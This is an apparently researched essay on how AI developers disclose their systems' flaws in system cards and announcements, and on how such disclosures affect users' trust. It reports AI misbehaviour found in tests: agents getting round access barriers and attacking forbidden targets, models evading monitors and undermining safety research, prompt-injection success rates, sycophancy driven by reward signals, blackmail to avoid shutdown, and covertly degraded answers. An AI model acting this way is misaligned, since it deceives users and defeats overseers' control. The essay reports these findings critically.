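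All three groups that received information about the model's accuracy followed its suggestions more often than the group that saw only the suggestions. Even the people who had simply read that the model was wrong one time in five followed it more often. Perhaps they had expected worse, like the disappointed user in the earlier calculation. The group that saw the model's accuracy for similar people had the largest increase in following correct suggestions.

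The researchers had also chosen the model's eight wrong suggestions so that the extra figures were helpful for half of them and misleading for the other half. For example, the figure for similar people was below 80% in the helpful cases and above 80% in the misleading ones. Compared with people who saw only suggestions, those who also saw confidence or accuracy figures followed fewer of the wrong suggestions when the figure was low and more when it was high. They used the figures sensibly, but the figures were sometimes wrong. The second model correctly predicted whether the first was right only 66% of the time.

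Reporting weak spots and reporting confidence both seem to have helped calibrate people's trust in a study by Behzad and colleagues. They suggest that reporting weak spots worked slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant.

None of this showed up in people's ratings afterwards. The four groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI to give useful suggestions, on a scale from 0 to 100, or in how much they agreed that it "knows its own limitations", even though one group had just read about those limitations 50 times, including practice.

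Unlike the teacher, the participants were new to the system and found out after every judgment whether they had been right.

### Admissions against interest

A company usually has a commercial reason to keep quiet about its product's flaws, so admitting one is evidence of honesty. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that an honest company would publish a certain flaw 80% of the time but a dishonest one only 20%. If the company publishes the flaw, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is honest from 50% to 80%. If a law forced every company to publish, the admission would not be evidence of honesty, because both kinds of company would make it.

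Psychologists have tested a related idea by comparing one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for something, with two-sided messages, which also mention arguments against it. In a 1999 meta-analysis, described in the psychology blog post *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 of these studies, with a total of 20,111 participants. The results depended on whether the message answered the opposing arguments and whether it was an advertisement.

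| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided one | Answers the points against it | Only mentions them |
|---|---|---|
| Not advertising | More credible and more persuasive | No more credible, and less persuasive |
| Advertising | No significant difference, but few studies | More credible, but no more persuasive |

A limitations section resembles an advertisement because it is a company's message about its own product. The company often can't rebut the criticism it discloses, since the flaw is real and hasn't been fixed. The closest match is therefore the bottom right of the table, where people believe the company more but don't want the product more.

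Trusting the developer more can lower a user's trust in the system. Suppose a frank admission persuades the satisfied user from the earlier calculation to give the developer's tests more weight. Her trust in the developer rises, and her trust in the system rightly falls further. The same admission would raise the disappointed user's trust in both.

Advertisers also choose which flaws to admit. *When Small Means Comfortable* (2003) tested advertisements in which the drawback implied a benefit, such as a lack of space that made for a cozy atmosphere. Admitting a drawback made the source more credible, and linking it to a benefit led people to think better of that benefit, especially when they had enough time to think about the message. If a chatbot is slow because it checks its answers, its developer could honestly make the same kind of link. But a flaw such as inventing a verdict on a pupil's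 essay doesn't seem to imply any benefit.

Existing users might be a poor audience for two-sided messages. American research during the war against Japan, published in 1949, found that one-sided messages worked better on people who already agreed, and two-sided messages on people who didn't. Someone who has happily used ChatGPT for a year is closer to the first group. But a later meta-analysis didn't support the theory that predicted this difference between audiences, so it isn't a firm rule. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed meta-analyses of many choices in message design and found that the effects were generally small and varied a lot between cases.

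Timing can also matter. Public-relations researchers say that an organisation "steals thunder" when it reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. In a 2005 experiment, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered an organisation more credible when it announced a crisis itself than when someone else reported it first. People who found it more credible also tended to think the crisis was less serious.

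However, the experiment compared two ways of hearing bad news, and didn't compare either with hearing nothing. It gives companies good reason to disclose a flaw early if it will come out anyway, but it can't show that they gain by revealing a flaw nobody else would have noticed. The second finding also raises a concern about calibration, since a flaw is equally serious whether or not the developer mentions it first.

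### Three chatbots and a missing number

Economists have argued that companies will disclose their flaws without being made to, because buyers will assume the worst if they don't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose three developers sell chatbots that give correct answers 95%, 70% and 60% of the time. Buyers know the three figures but not which chatbot each belongs to. Each developer can publish its true figure at no cost or publish nothing, but can't lie. Each wants buyers to think as highly of its chatbot as possible.

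1. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 75%. The developer of the best chatbot can do better by publishing 95%, so it does.
2. Buyers now know that any chatbot without a figure is one of the other two, so they expect 65%. The developer of the middle one does better by publishing 70%.
3. Only the worst chatbot is left. Buyers know that its accuracy is 60% whether or not its developer publishes the figure.

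So the developer of the middle chatbot gains trust by admitting that 30% of its answers are wrong. That figure is fairly bad, but buyers who saw no figure would have assumed a worse one.

This argument depends on buyers being suspicious. If they assume a chatbot without a figure is average, they expect 75% from it, and the developer of the middle one loses five points by disclosing its 70%. Disclosure can hurt that developer even if some buyers are suspicious. If two-thirds of buyers expect 75% and the rest assume the worst, the average expectation is exactly 70%, so the developer is better off keeping quiet when more than two-thirds are trusting.

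In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how people behave in such a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough when they saw no number. If receivers had been as suspicious as assumed in the theory, senders would have gained nothing by hiding a low number. The senders understood the game. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess generously, and on average their expectations were accurate.

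Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion about silence when people receiving the information didn't get repeated feedback. Feedback made a similar difference in the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues. Chatbot users get hardly any such feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards what a company chose not to publish. A VoxEU column on this research recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

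The teacher could easily make the receivers' mistake. Suppose she reads OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT can't reliably identify AI-written text, then finds a rival chatbot whose developer hasn't mentioned the subject. She might take her essays to the rival, which may be just as bad at judging them. OpenAI would look worse than the rival for having disclosed the flaw, and she would know no more about the rival than she knew about ChatGPT the year before.

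Real developers also don't fit the economists' assumptions. They choose their own tests, so their figures may not be comparable. The argument requires buyers to know that the seller has the information, but a user can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing about essays is hiding a bad result or never ran the test.

An incomplete list of flaws can also mislead readers. If a company lists nine flaws, a reader may assume the list is complete and trust everything else more. This is reasonable only if the company looked hard for flaws and published all the ones it found.

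### Advice that people distrust and follow

Admitting something can also change what people do without making them trust the source more. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this with small lotteries in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). In their first experiment, they paired 120 advisors with 120 choosers at a mobile laboratory in Pittsburgh. Each chooser could enter one of two die-roll lotteries. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred it.

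In 93 of the pairs, the researchers gave the advisor a conflict of interest by offering them a prize only if the chooser took lottery B. Some of these advisors had to admit this in writing, and the others had to keep it to themselves. The chooser then chose a lottery while the advisor watched. Afterwards, the researchers measured trust by asking choosers to rate privately, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the advisor had put their interests first.

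The table shows the results for choosers whose advisor recommended the worse lottery. It includes a second experiment with bigger prizes, and a third in which the researchers sometimes told the chooser about the conflict privately instead of having the advisor admit it.

| Experiment | How the chooser learned of the conflict | Trust | Took the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Didn't learn of it | 3.35 | 53% |
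| 1 | From the advisor | 2.86 | 81% |
| 2, bigger prizes | Didn't learn of it | 3.12 | 36% |
| 2, bigger prizes | From the advisor | 2.48 | 82% |
| 3 | From the advisor | 2.97 | 84% |
| 3 | From the researchers | 2.76 | 52% |

When advisors admitted their conflict of interest, choosers trusted the advice less but followed it more. They said they felt uncomfortable turning it down and wanted to help the advisor. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, where refusing becomes awkward once both people know what one of them wants. In the third experiment, some choosers learned of the conflict from the researchers instead, and knew that the advisor was unaware they had been told. They trusted the advice about as little as choosers who heard of the conflict from the advisor, but followed it much less.

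The evidence that behaviour changed is stronger than the evidence that trust fell. The figures above leave out pairs whose advisor recommended the better lottery. Among all 93 pairs with a conflict in the first experiment, the drop in trust was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), but the share of choosers who took the worse lottery still rose from 42% to 76%.

This pressure probably doesn't affect chatbot users much. When the teacher ignores ChatGPT's assessment of an essay, she isn't depriving anyone of a prize, and no one from OpenAI is watching her decide. In later experiments, Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds afterwards, and the teacher can do both.

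Still, the lottery results strongly support Lee and See's (2004) point in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it.

### Flaws of competence and breaches of honesty

The advisors admitted to a motive, while a limitations section mostly describes a lack of ability. Research on trust repair suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In experiments published in 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job applicant who was accused over an incorrect tax return from a previous job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, but a denial worked better when the applicant was accused of breaking them on purpose.

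The usual explanation is that people infer less from a single failure of competence than from a single failure of honesty. Competent people make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology suggests that the person will do better. Admitting to cheating even once is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest people rarely cheat, and regret doesn't cancel that evidence. Kim and colleagues also found that an apology had been the better choice when evidence of guilt emerged later, and they weren't recommending false denials.

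Admitting a motive falls somewhere between the two, because having an interest in someone's decision isn't the same as deceiving them. The results are correspondingly mixed:

- **Sponsored content:** *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* combined 61 papers and found that telling people a company had paid for the content made them think less of the brand and the source, and find the content less credible.
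- **Payments to doctors:** When patients learned about their doctors' financial ties to industry, they became more aware of them but didn't trust their doctors less or miss more appointments, according to an experiment by Rose and colleagues that *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes.
- **Surgeons:** Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, found that patients trusted surgeons more after the surgeons admitted that their specialty inclined them towards surgery. These patients were also more likely to have an operation.
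- **Bloggers:** Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's conflict of interest as a sign of expertise, and so find the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

(Studies of people who disclose that they used AI in their own work answer a different question, since they measure trust in the person and not in the AI system.)

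In its statement about AI-written essays, OpenAI admitted limited competence, the kind of flaw people forgive most easily. A chatbot's false claim to have read a source is harder to classify. Its developer may consider the claim a technical error, but to the user it looks like a lie, and apologizing for a lie may not help much.

When a flaw is old, users may also question whether the company has been honest about it. The teacher has been asking ChatGPT about essays for months, so she may want to know when OpenAI found out that it can't judge them. If OpenAI published the problem as soon as it knew, she has learned about a weakness in the product. If it had known all along and said nothing while she graded essays, she may also trust its other statements less.

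## What system cards say about known flaws, and who reads them

Users can look in a company's system cards to find out what it knew about its system, and when. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published in September 2026, is roughly 40,000 words long and would take the teacher nearly three hours to read. The section on hallucinations is about 120 words and a chart. OpenAI gives far more space to hacking, attempts to trick the model, and staged tests that rarely resemble anything she does with ChatGPT.

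### From two pages to three hundred

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards as one- or two-page descriptions of a single trained model. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces what followed. In 2022 Meta published a prototype "system card" that explained a whole product to the public, starting with how Instagram ranks the posts in a feed. OpenAI then used the name for its report on GPT-4, which was closer to a safety assessment. More than 50 experts had helped test the model, and OpenAI warned that the report's examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

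Companies later tied their cards to their own rules for releasing models. The rules OpenAI applied to GPT-4o, for instance, barred the release of any model that still posed a high risk in areas such as cybersecurity or biological threats after safeguards were added. A company therefore has to use its card to justify a release as well as describe a product, which helps explain why so much of the card concerns dangers most users never meet.

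Cards also change after publication, so someone who reads one on the first day can miss later corrections and warnings. By 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI had made six entries in the card's change log. One replaced health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. Another added a warning that seeing no failures in a test doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

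Companies sometimes release a model before its card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, but the following April, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. After Google published one, Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, a governance expert, who said the delay and the missing test results suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing. Early users also had time to form their own idea of how Gemini behaved before they could read about its limitations.

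### Three companies' cards

Anthropic publishes the longest cards. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.) The September card for their successors had more than 200, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called an OpenAI card "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

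Google's model cards are much shorter. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page describes them as simple, structured overviews. Google has also started to publish longer documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, about 80 of them on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

The short cards have a section headed "Known Limitations", so the flaws are easy to find, though there isn't much to read. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, the section is two paragraphs long and refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for more. In the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card, the section only refers readers to the card for an older model.

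OpenAI and Anthropic tend to report a flaw beside the test that revealed it, where users may not think to look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an example from Anthropic's November card. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology projects, and most participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without it. But Anthropic also found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. A graduate student who uses Claude to review papers would want to know about these flaws, but would have to look in the card's section on biological threats to find them.

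The table compares four disclosures by the details that could help a user decide what to do.

| Flaw | Rate | When it happens | Severity | Advice beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions (GPT-6 Astra) | 4.3% | In deliberately difficult workplace tests, with the instructions users get by default | Not graded | None |
| Shallow use of literature (Mythos 5.2) | None | In expert biology projects | "Subtle yet pervasive" | None in the passage Mowshowitz quotes |
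| Hallucinations (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | None | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Out-of-date knowledge (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | None | In some domains, which Google doesn't name | Knowledge may stop at January 2025 | None |

OpenAI's figure is the most precise, but a user could still misread it. The company ran those workplace tests twice, once on the model alone and once with a policy telling the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, it made little difference (3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it). Many other tests in the card cover only the model alone, so their results don't describe the complete product that people use.

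Ratios are even harder to use. In one test, OpenAI gave each model a task that needed a web search, disabled the search tool, and checked whether the final answer disclosed this. The accompanying text gives Sol's failure rate only as more than ten times Astra's, and the actual rates appear only in a chart. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, and users would have good reason to react differently to each.

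### Four kinds of flaw

Most people think of an AI system's flaws as ordinary errors. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash can have the "general limitations of foundation models," such as hallucinations. A user can notice a hallucination if she knows the subject or checks the answer, so a history teacher might catch an invented treaty but miss an invented side effect of a drug.

The same short section also mentions slow responses and time-outs, which users would notice without the card. The knowledge cutoff dates are more useful. Google gives the model's cutoff as March 2026 but adds that in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025, 14 months earlier. Someone who asks about a rule that changed in between could get a fluent description of the old rule and never learn that it had changed.

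Other misbehaviour has appeared only in situations a company staged to provoke it. In one test in the Astra card, the model is doing office work when it meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access to a file. OpenAI wants it to respect the barrier. Astra looked for a way round in 19% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI describes the situations as mostly low-stakes and ran them without its usual safeguards.

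A user whose AI agent finishes a job may be pleased with the result and never ask how the agent got it, so she wouldn't notice a flaw in its methods. Other staged tests don't resemble anything in a user's life. In one, OpenAI gave the models nearly impossible hacking problems and placed a second, forbidden target in the testing equipment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

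The worst of these figures are for Sol, a model people were already using. OpenAI built the test with barriers after it had finished training Astra, so it couldn't have published the result when it released Sol. Existing users sometimes learn of a flaw late because nobody had a test for it, which partly answers the teacher's question about what the company knew. They also learn of it in a document about a newer model, which uses the old flaw to show how much better the newer model is.

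Weaknesses to attack cause harm only if somebody exploits them. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to read and follow. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra and Sol. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

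A user might take 8.5% as the risk from one malicious web page. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever the scenario, and that attempts are independent. Then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085,

which makes p about 0.6%. If instead a few scenarios always succeed and the rest never do, the average chance per attempt is the full 8.5%. The real figure presumably lies somewhere between. Either way, a user probably won't notice a successful attack, because the attacker has every reason to leave the visible answer looking normal.

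Some limits are restrictions that the developer chose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that stop the model from doing certain tasks in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Users can easily notice these restrictions when the model refuses a request, but they may mistake the refusal for a lack of ability.

The June card for Fable 5 said that, to slow down some kinds of AI development, Anthropic would make the model's answers worse without telling the user. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

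Those two percentages together are less reassuring than the first one alone. If nearly all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average number of requests, then about 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1) would have been affected, or a smaller share if they were heavier users. An engineer at such a company would have seen only a poor answer and blamed the model's ability or her own question.

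Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company noted in its changelog that an earlier version had described the initial form of these safeguards. The restriction affected very few people, but it concerned honesty more than competence, and research on trust repair suggests that people forgive lapses in honesty less readily.

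### What outside reviewers found

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. In the December 2025 edition, companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed the criteria.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how the assessors award points. The first 18 points concern training data, and Anthropic earned three, for describing how it acquires data, identifying its web crawler, and telling users when it trains on their conversations. It refused to disclose the size of its training data or the mix of languages, calling this information proprietary. Anthropic also said it processes data using several methods, "including" two that it named, but the assessors withheld that point, partly because readers couldn't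 tell whether the list was complete.

Many limitations sections would fail by that standard. Google Cloud's help page about Gemini products introduces the limitations with the words "include (but aren't limited to)". This is honest, and probably unavoidable, but a reader can't tell how much is missing. The index also measures how much a company publishes, not how much anybody learns from it. A developer can earn a point for naming its web crawler, but that wouldn't help a ChatGPT or Claude user judge an answer.

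*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how the company presents bad news. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models. Their main complaint was that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public.

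Simula also found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways. In tests by the UK government's AI security institute, it was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. It was also less resistant to prompt injection and handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic had reported all this in the card, but under a reassuring headline. The researchers considered this the clearest case of the company presenting the model as better than the evidence showed. Someone who read only the summary could therefore have come to trust the model more, despite the problems described in the details.

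Simula also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and similar problems with reproducibility at all three companies. It criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details of contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. But it rated Anthropic above both rivals on disclosing contamination and on comparing its models with competitors'.

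A company can disclose a decline prominently. In one of the seven points at the top of the Astra card, OpenAI states plainly that its ability to monitor the model's reasoning has decreased. Four of the other points are about improvements, and none of the seven is about hallucinations.

### What the law requires

Google made its Seoul promise voluntarily, and most disclosure of everyday flaws is still voluntary. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does require developers of general-purpose models to document limitations, but mainly for other companies. Developers must give businesses that build a model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The EU's AI Office can request more detailed technical documentation. The public gets a summary of the training data.

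The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply and includes a standard documentation form. Signatories that develop the most capable models also agree to send the AI Office a safety report, and to publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including software intended for evaluating pupils' learning. Suppliers must give organisations that use these systems instructions covering how accurate they are and when they may fail. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules. The rules probably wouldn't help a teacher who decides by herself to show an essay to a general-purpose chatbot.

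California's SB 53, also from 2025, does require developers releasing a new frontier model to publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. The largest developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to disasters such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a false accusation against a pupil, though serious, falls far below the threshold.

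Neither law requires OpenAI to tell the teacher that ChatGPT can't identify AI-written essays, so she can count the company's admission as some evidence of its honesty.

### Who reads the cards, and how everyone else finds out

Samadi says a card has to serve users who want to know the system's limits, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists, business customers, and the company's own staff. Serving them all in one document is difficult because most users can't follow technical detail, and simple language leaves it out. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it hopes fuller information will help developers in particular.

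There appear to be no published figures on how many people read system cards, or how many of those readers use the system. The readers who write publicly about the cards are researchers, journalists and bloggers, and even they don't read everything. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many cards, says he now concentrates on what is new. That makes sense for his regular readers, but such reviews will tend to omit a flaw that persists from one model to the next, although it may affect more people than anything new.

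Companies also write shorter versions of their system cards. Anthropic describes its Transparency Hub as accessible highlights from its technical assessments, but the entry on measured capabilities in the summary table for Claude Opus 4.7 only refers readers to section 8 of the card. OpenAI publishes its overview of Astra's safety on a separate page that links to the full card.

A launch announcement probably reaches more people than either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions Fable's safeguards near the top, as the reason the company can offer the model to everyone. Advertisers also link drawbacks to benefits in this way, and in this case the link is real.

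News reports can bring a disclosure to people who would never open a system card, but they can leave out its conditions. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers pushed it to, and that these findings come largely from tests in which they told it to do so. The line under the headline of Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes Astra as "capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors". That is true of the model's ability, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model does this of its own accord.

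Bloggers and people on social media are often faster. Willison wrote about Fable 5's hidden restriction the day after Anthropic published the card. He quoted the passage, so his readers saw the company's estimate along with his objections. But he had picked out one unusual detail from a 319-page document, and it is a poor guide to the rest.

Help pages differ because people usually come to them with a problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's quirks by what a developer might see, such as a turn that ends before the work is finished, and links each one to advice. A developer can therefore find the right entry without knowing the cause. But this only works for flaws that people notice. The teacher believed the wrong verdicts on the essays, so she had no reason to look them up.

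The product can also reveal a flaw directly, through a disclaimer, a refusal, or a pause to ask for approval before buying something. These signals reach people while they are using the system, including those who have never heard of system cards. Users can also ask an AI about flaws. Mowshowitz suggests that readers who find his review confusing ask Fable, Opus or Sol about it. The teacher could ask ChatGPT whether it can recognise AI-written essays, but would then have to decide whether to believe the answer.

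## Disclosures that reached people already using the system

AI companies have disclosed flaws to people who, unlike most participants in the experiments, had used their products for months or years. Three of these cases have detailed public records. OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had suddenly begun to flatter its users. Anthropic published one system card that reported blackmail in a test and another that revealed a hidden limit on help with AI research. No one randomly assigned people to read these disclosures, so the cases are poor evidence of cause and effect, but they show how some users and commentators responded and what the companies did next.

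### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model praised them extravagantly, a behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI later said that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

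OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The fuller account told users why the model had behaved strangely, but it couldn't warn them because the earlier version was already back.

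In the fuller account, OpenAI says it trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model to produce more answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

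OpenAI also admitted that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

Users who hadn't noticed the flattery had the most to learn from this. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the teacher asks ChatGPT to assess her lesson plans, half of which are good. If a balanced model praises 90% of the good plans and 30% of the poor ones, a plan it praises has a 75% chance of being good. If a flattering model praises 98% of the good plans and 90% of the poor ones, the chance is only 52%, so she learns almost nothing from its praise. Someone who had enjoyed the compliments that weekend and noticed nothing wrong therefore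 had good reason to trust them much less.

She might also wonder about compliments from other weeks. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced", but also said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. She can't estimate from either statement how much the ordinary version flattered her.

Reactions to the two accounts differed a good deal. The forum user, responding to the short one, accused OpenAI of avoiding the main issue by describing the update as an attempt to improve the model's personality. The user also asked when people would get a real understanding of how the model changed from day to day. Willison (2025), the software developer who later publicised Fable 5's hidden restriction, called the same post "relatively thin". Two days later Willison was delighted with the longer one and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

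Willison had become more satisfied with the explanation, but that doesn't mean he trusted ChatGPT more. A user could admire the candour of the second account and still conclude from it that OpenAI's testing was weak. The forum post is closer to an ordinary user's reaction, but it comes from one person who was angry enough to write.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, and to treat problems such as unreliability, deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release even when users seemed happy. It hadn't announced the April update properly because it had expected the changes to be subtle. It said it would announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations, which is roughly what the forum user had asked for.

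Outside interest in the problem continued after the promises. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* returned to the April update after a New York Times article about chatbot answers that had sent people "spiraling". A company can explain a flaw well and still face new doubts when people hear about the harm such a flaw may do.

### Blackmail in a staged test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's fuller account. Nobody outside Anthropic's testing had used this model for long, but many people had formed an idea of how Claude behaved from ordinary use of earlier versions, which would have given them little reason to expect blackmail.

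One test in the system card used a fictional scenario in which the model learned that engineers planned to shut it down. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model often responded by threatening to reveal private information about the engineers. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) began with the model's ability to scheme and deceive, as well as its coding skills. Neither headline mentions that the scenario was fictional, though the first sentence of Nolan's summary does. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that Claude had blackmailed a real engineer.

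A column in Fortune (2025) collected early reactions. People in the columnist's network called the results "scary" and "crazy", and others on social media called them "alarming" and "wild". The columnist preferred the word "transparent" and wanted the same openness from every AI company, but also worried that a backlash might discourage other companies from being so open. These are comments on a test result, and we can't tell from them whether any of these people used Claude, or used it differently afterwards.

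David Manheim, quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude 4 You*, explained the columnist's worry by saying that if only one car company published how many people its cars had killed or injured, it would look far less safe than its rivals. According to the post, the blackmail was almost impossible to trigger unless someone was trying to, and OpenAI's o3 would do the same with less provocation.

Results from other companies' models appeared about a month later, and they support the comparison. Fortune (2025) reported how often each of five models resorted to blackmail when researchers placed it in the same test:

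| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

A Claude user who had switched to Gemini in May to avoid a model that blackmails would have gained nothing, at least by this measure. Testing several companies' models together makes this mistake less likely because readers can see whether only one product has the flaw.

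There is little sign that the coverage silenced Anthropic, which published a 319-page card the following year. But page count can't settle the columnist's question, because a company that had learned to withhold its worst result could still publish hundreds of pages about the others. A short card wouldn't prove that the company feared headlines either. Google was already late with its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a month before the coverage of Opus 4, so that coverage can't have caused the delay.

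The result probably should have changed most Claude users' trust only slightly. A teacher who uses Claude for lesson plans doesn't give it compromising secrets or the power to act on them. The result matters more to a business that lets an AI agent read its email and send messages unsupervised. In an even more extreme version of the test, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that version "extremely contrived" and didn't think anyone would currently set up a model that way.

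According to the Fortune column, the card also described a test in which the model acted as a whistleblower, alerting the authorities that someone was using it unethically. This result got less attention than the blackmail, but ordinary users have more reason to care about it. A user who asks Claude for advice on a tax problem might worry, even with nothing to hide, that the model would misunderstand her and report her.

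The blackmail happened only in a test, so Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had no faulty update to withdraw. Worried users had to decide for themselves whether the result applied to their own use, rather than wait for a rollback.

### A restriction users couldn't see

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics had expected the model either to do what they asked or to tell them that it wouldn't. Most of Fable's restrictions met that expectation. For example, when Anthropic's filters detected a risky request about biology or hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

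Anthropic treated requests about building the most advanced AI models differently. In the original card, which Willison quotes at length, the company wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways of making this happen:

- **Prompt modification** changes the instructions or request that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** alter the model's internal calculations while it writes an answer.
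- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it.

The company's reason was that it didn't want to help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. It already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but thought the people most willing to break the ban were the ones it most needed to stop. It said the restriction would cover work such as designing chips for machine learning and developing software for training large models.

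Criticism began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Fable was "definitely the smartest model available to the general public" but that he couldn't trust it in his own field. He doubted that he would always get the benefit of its ability.

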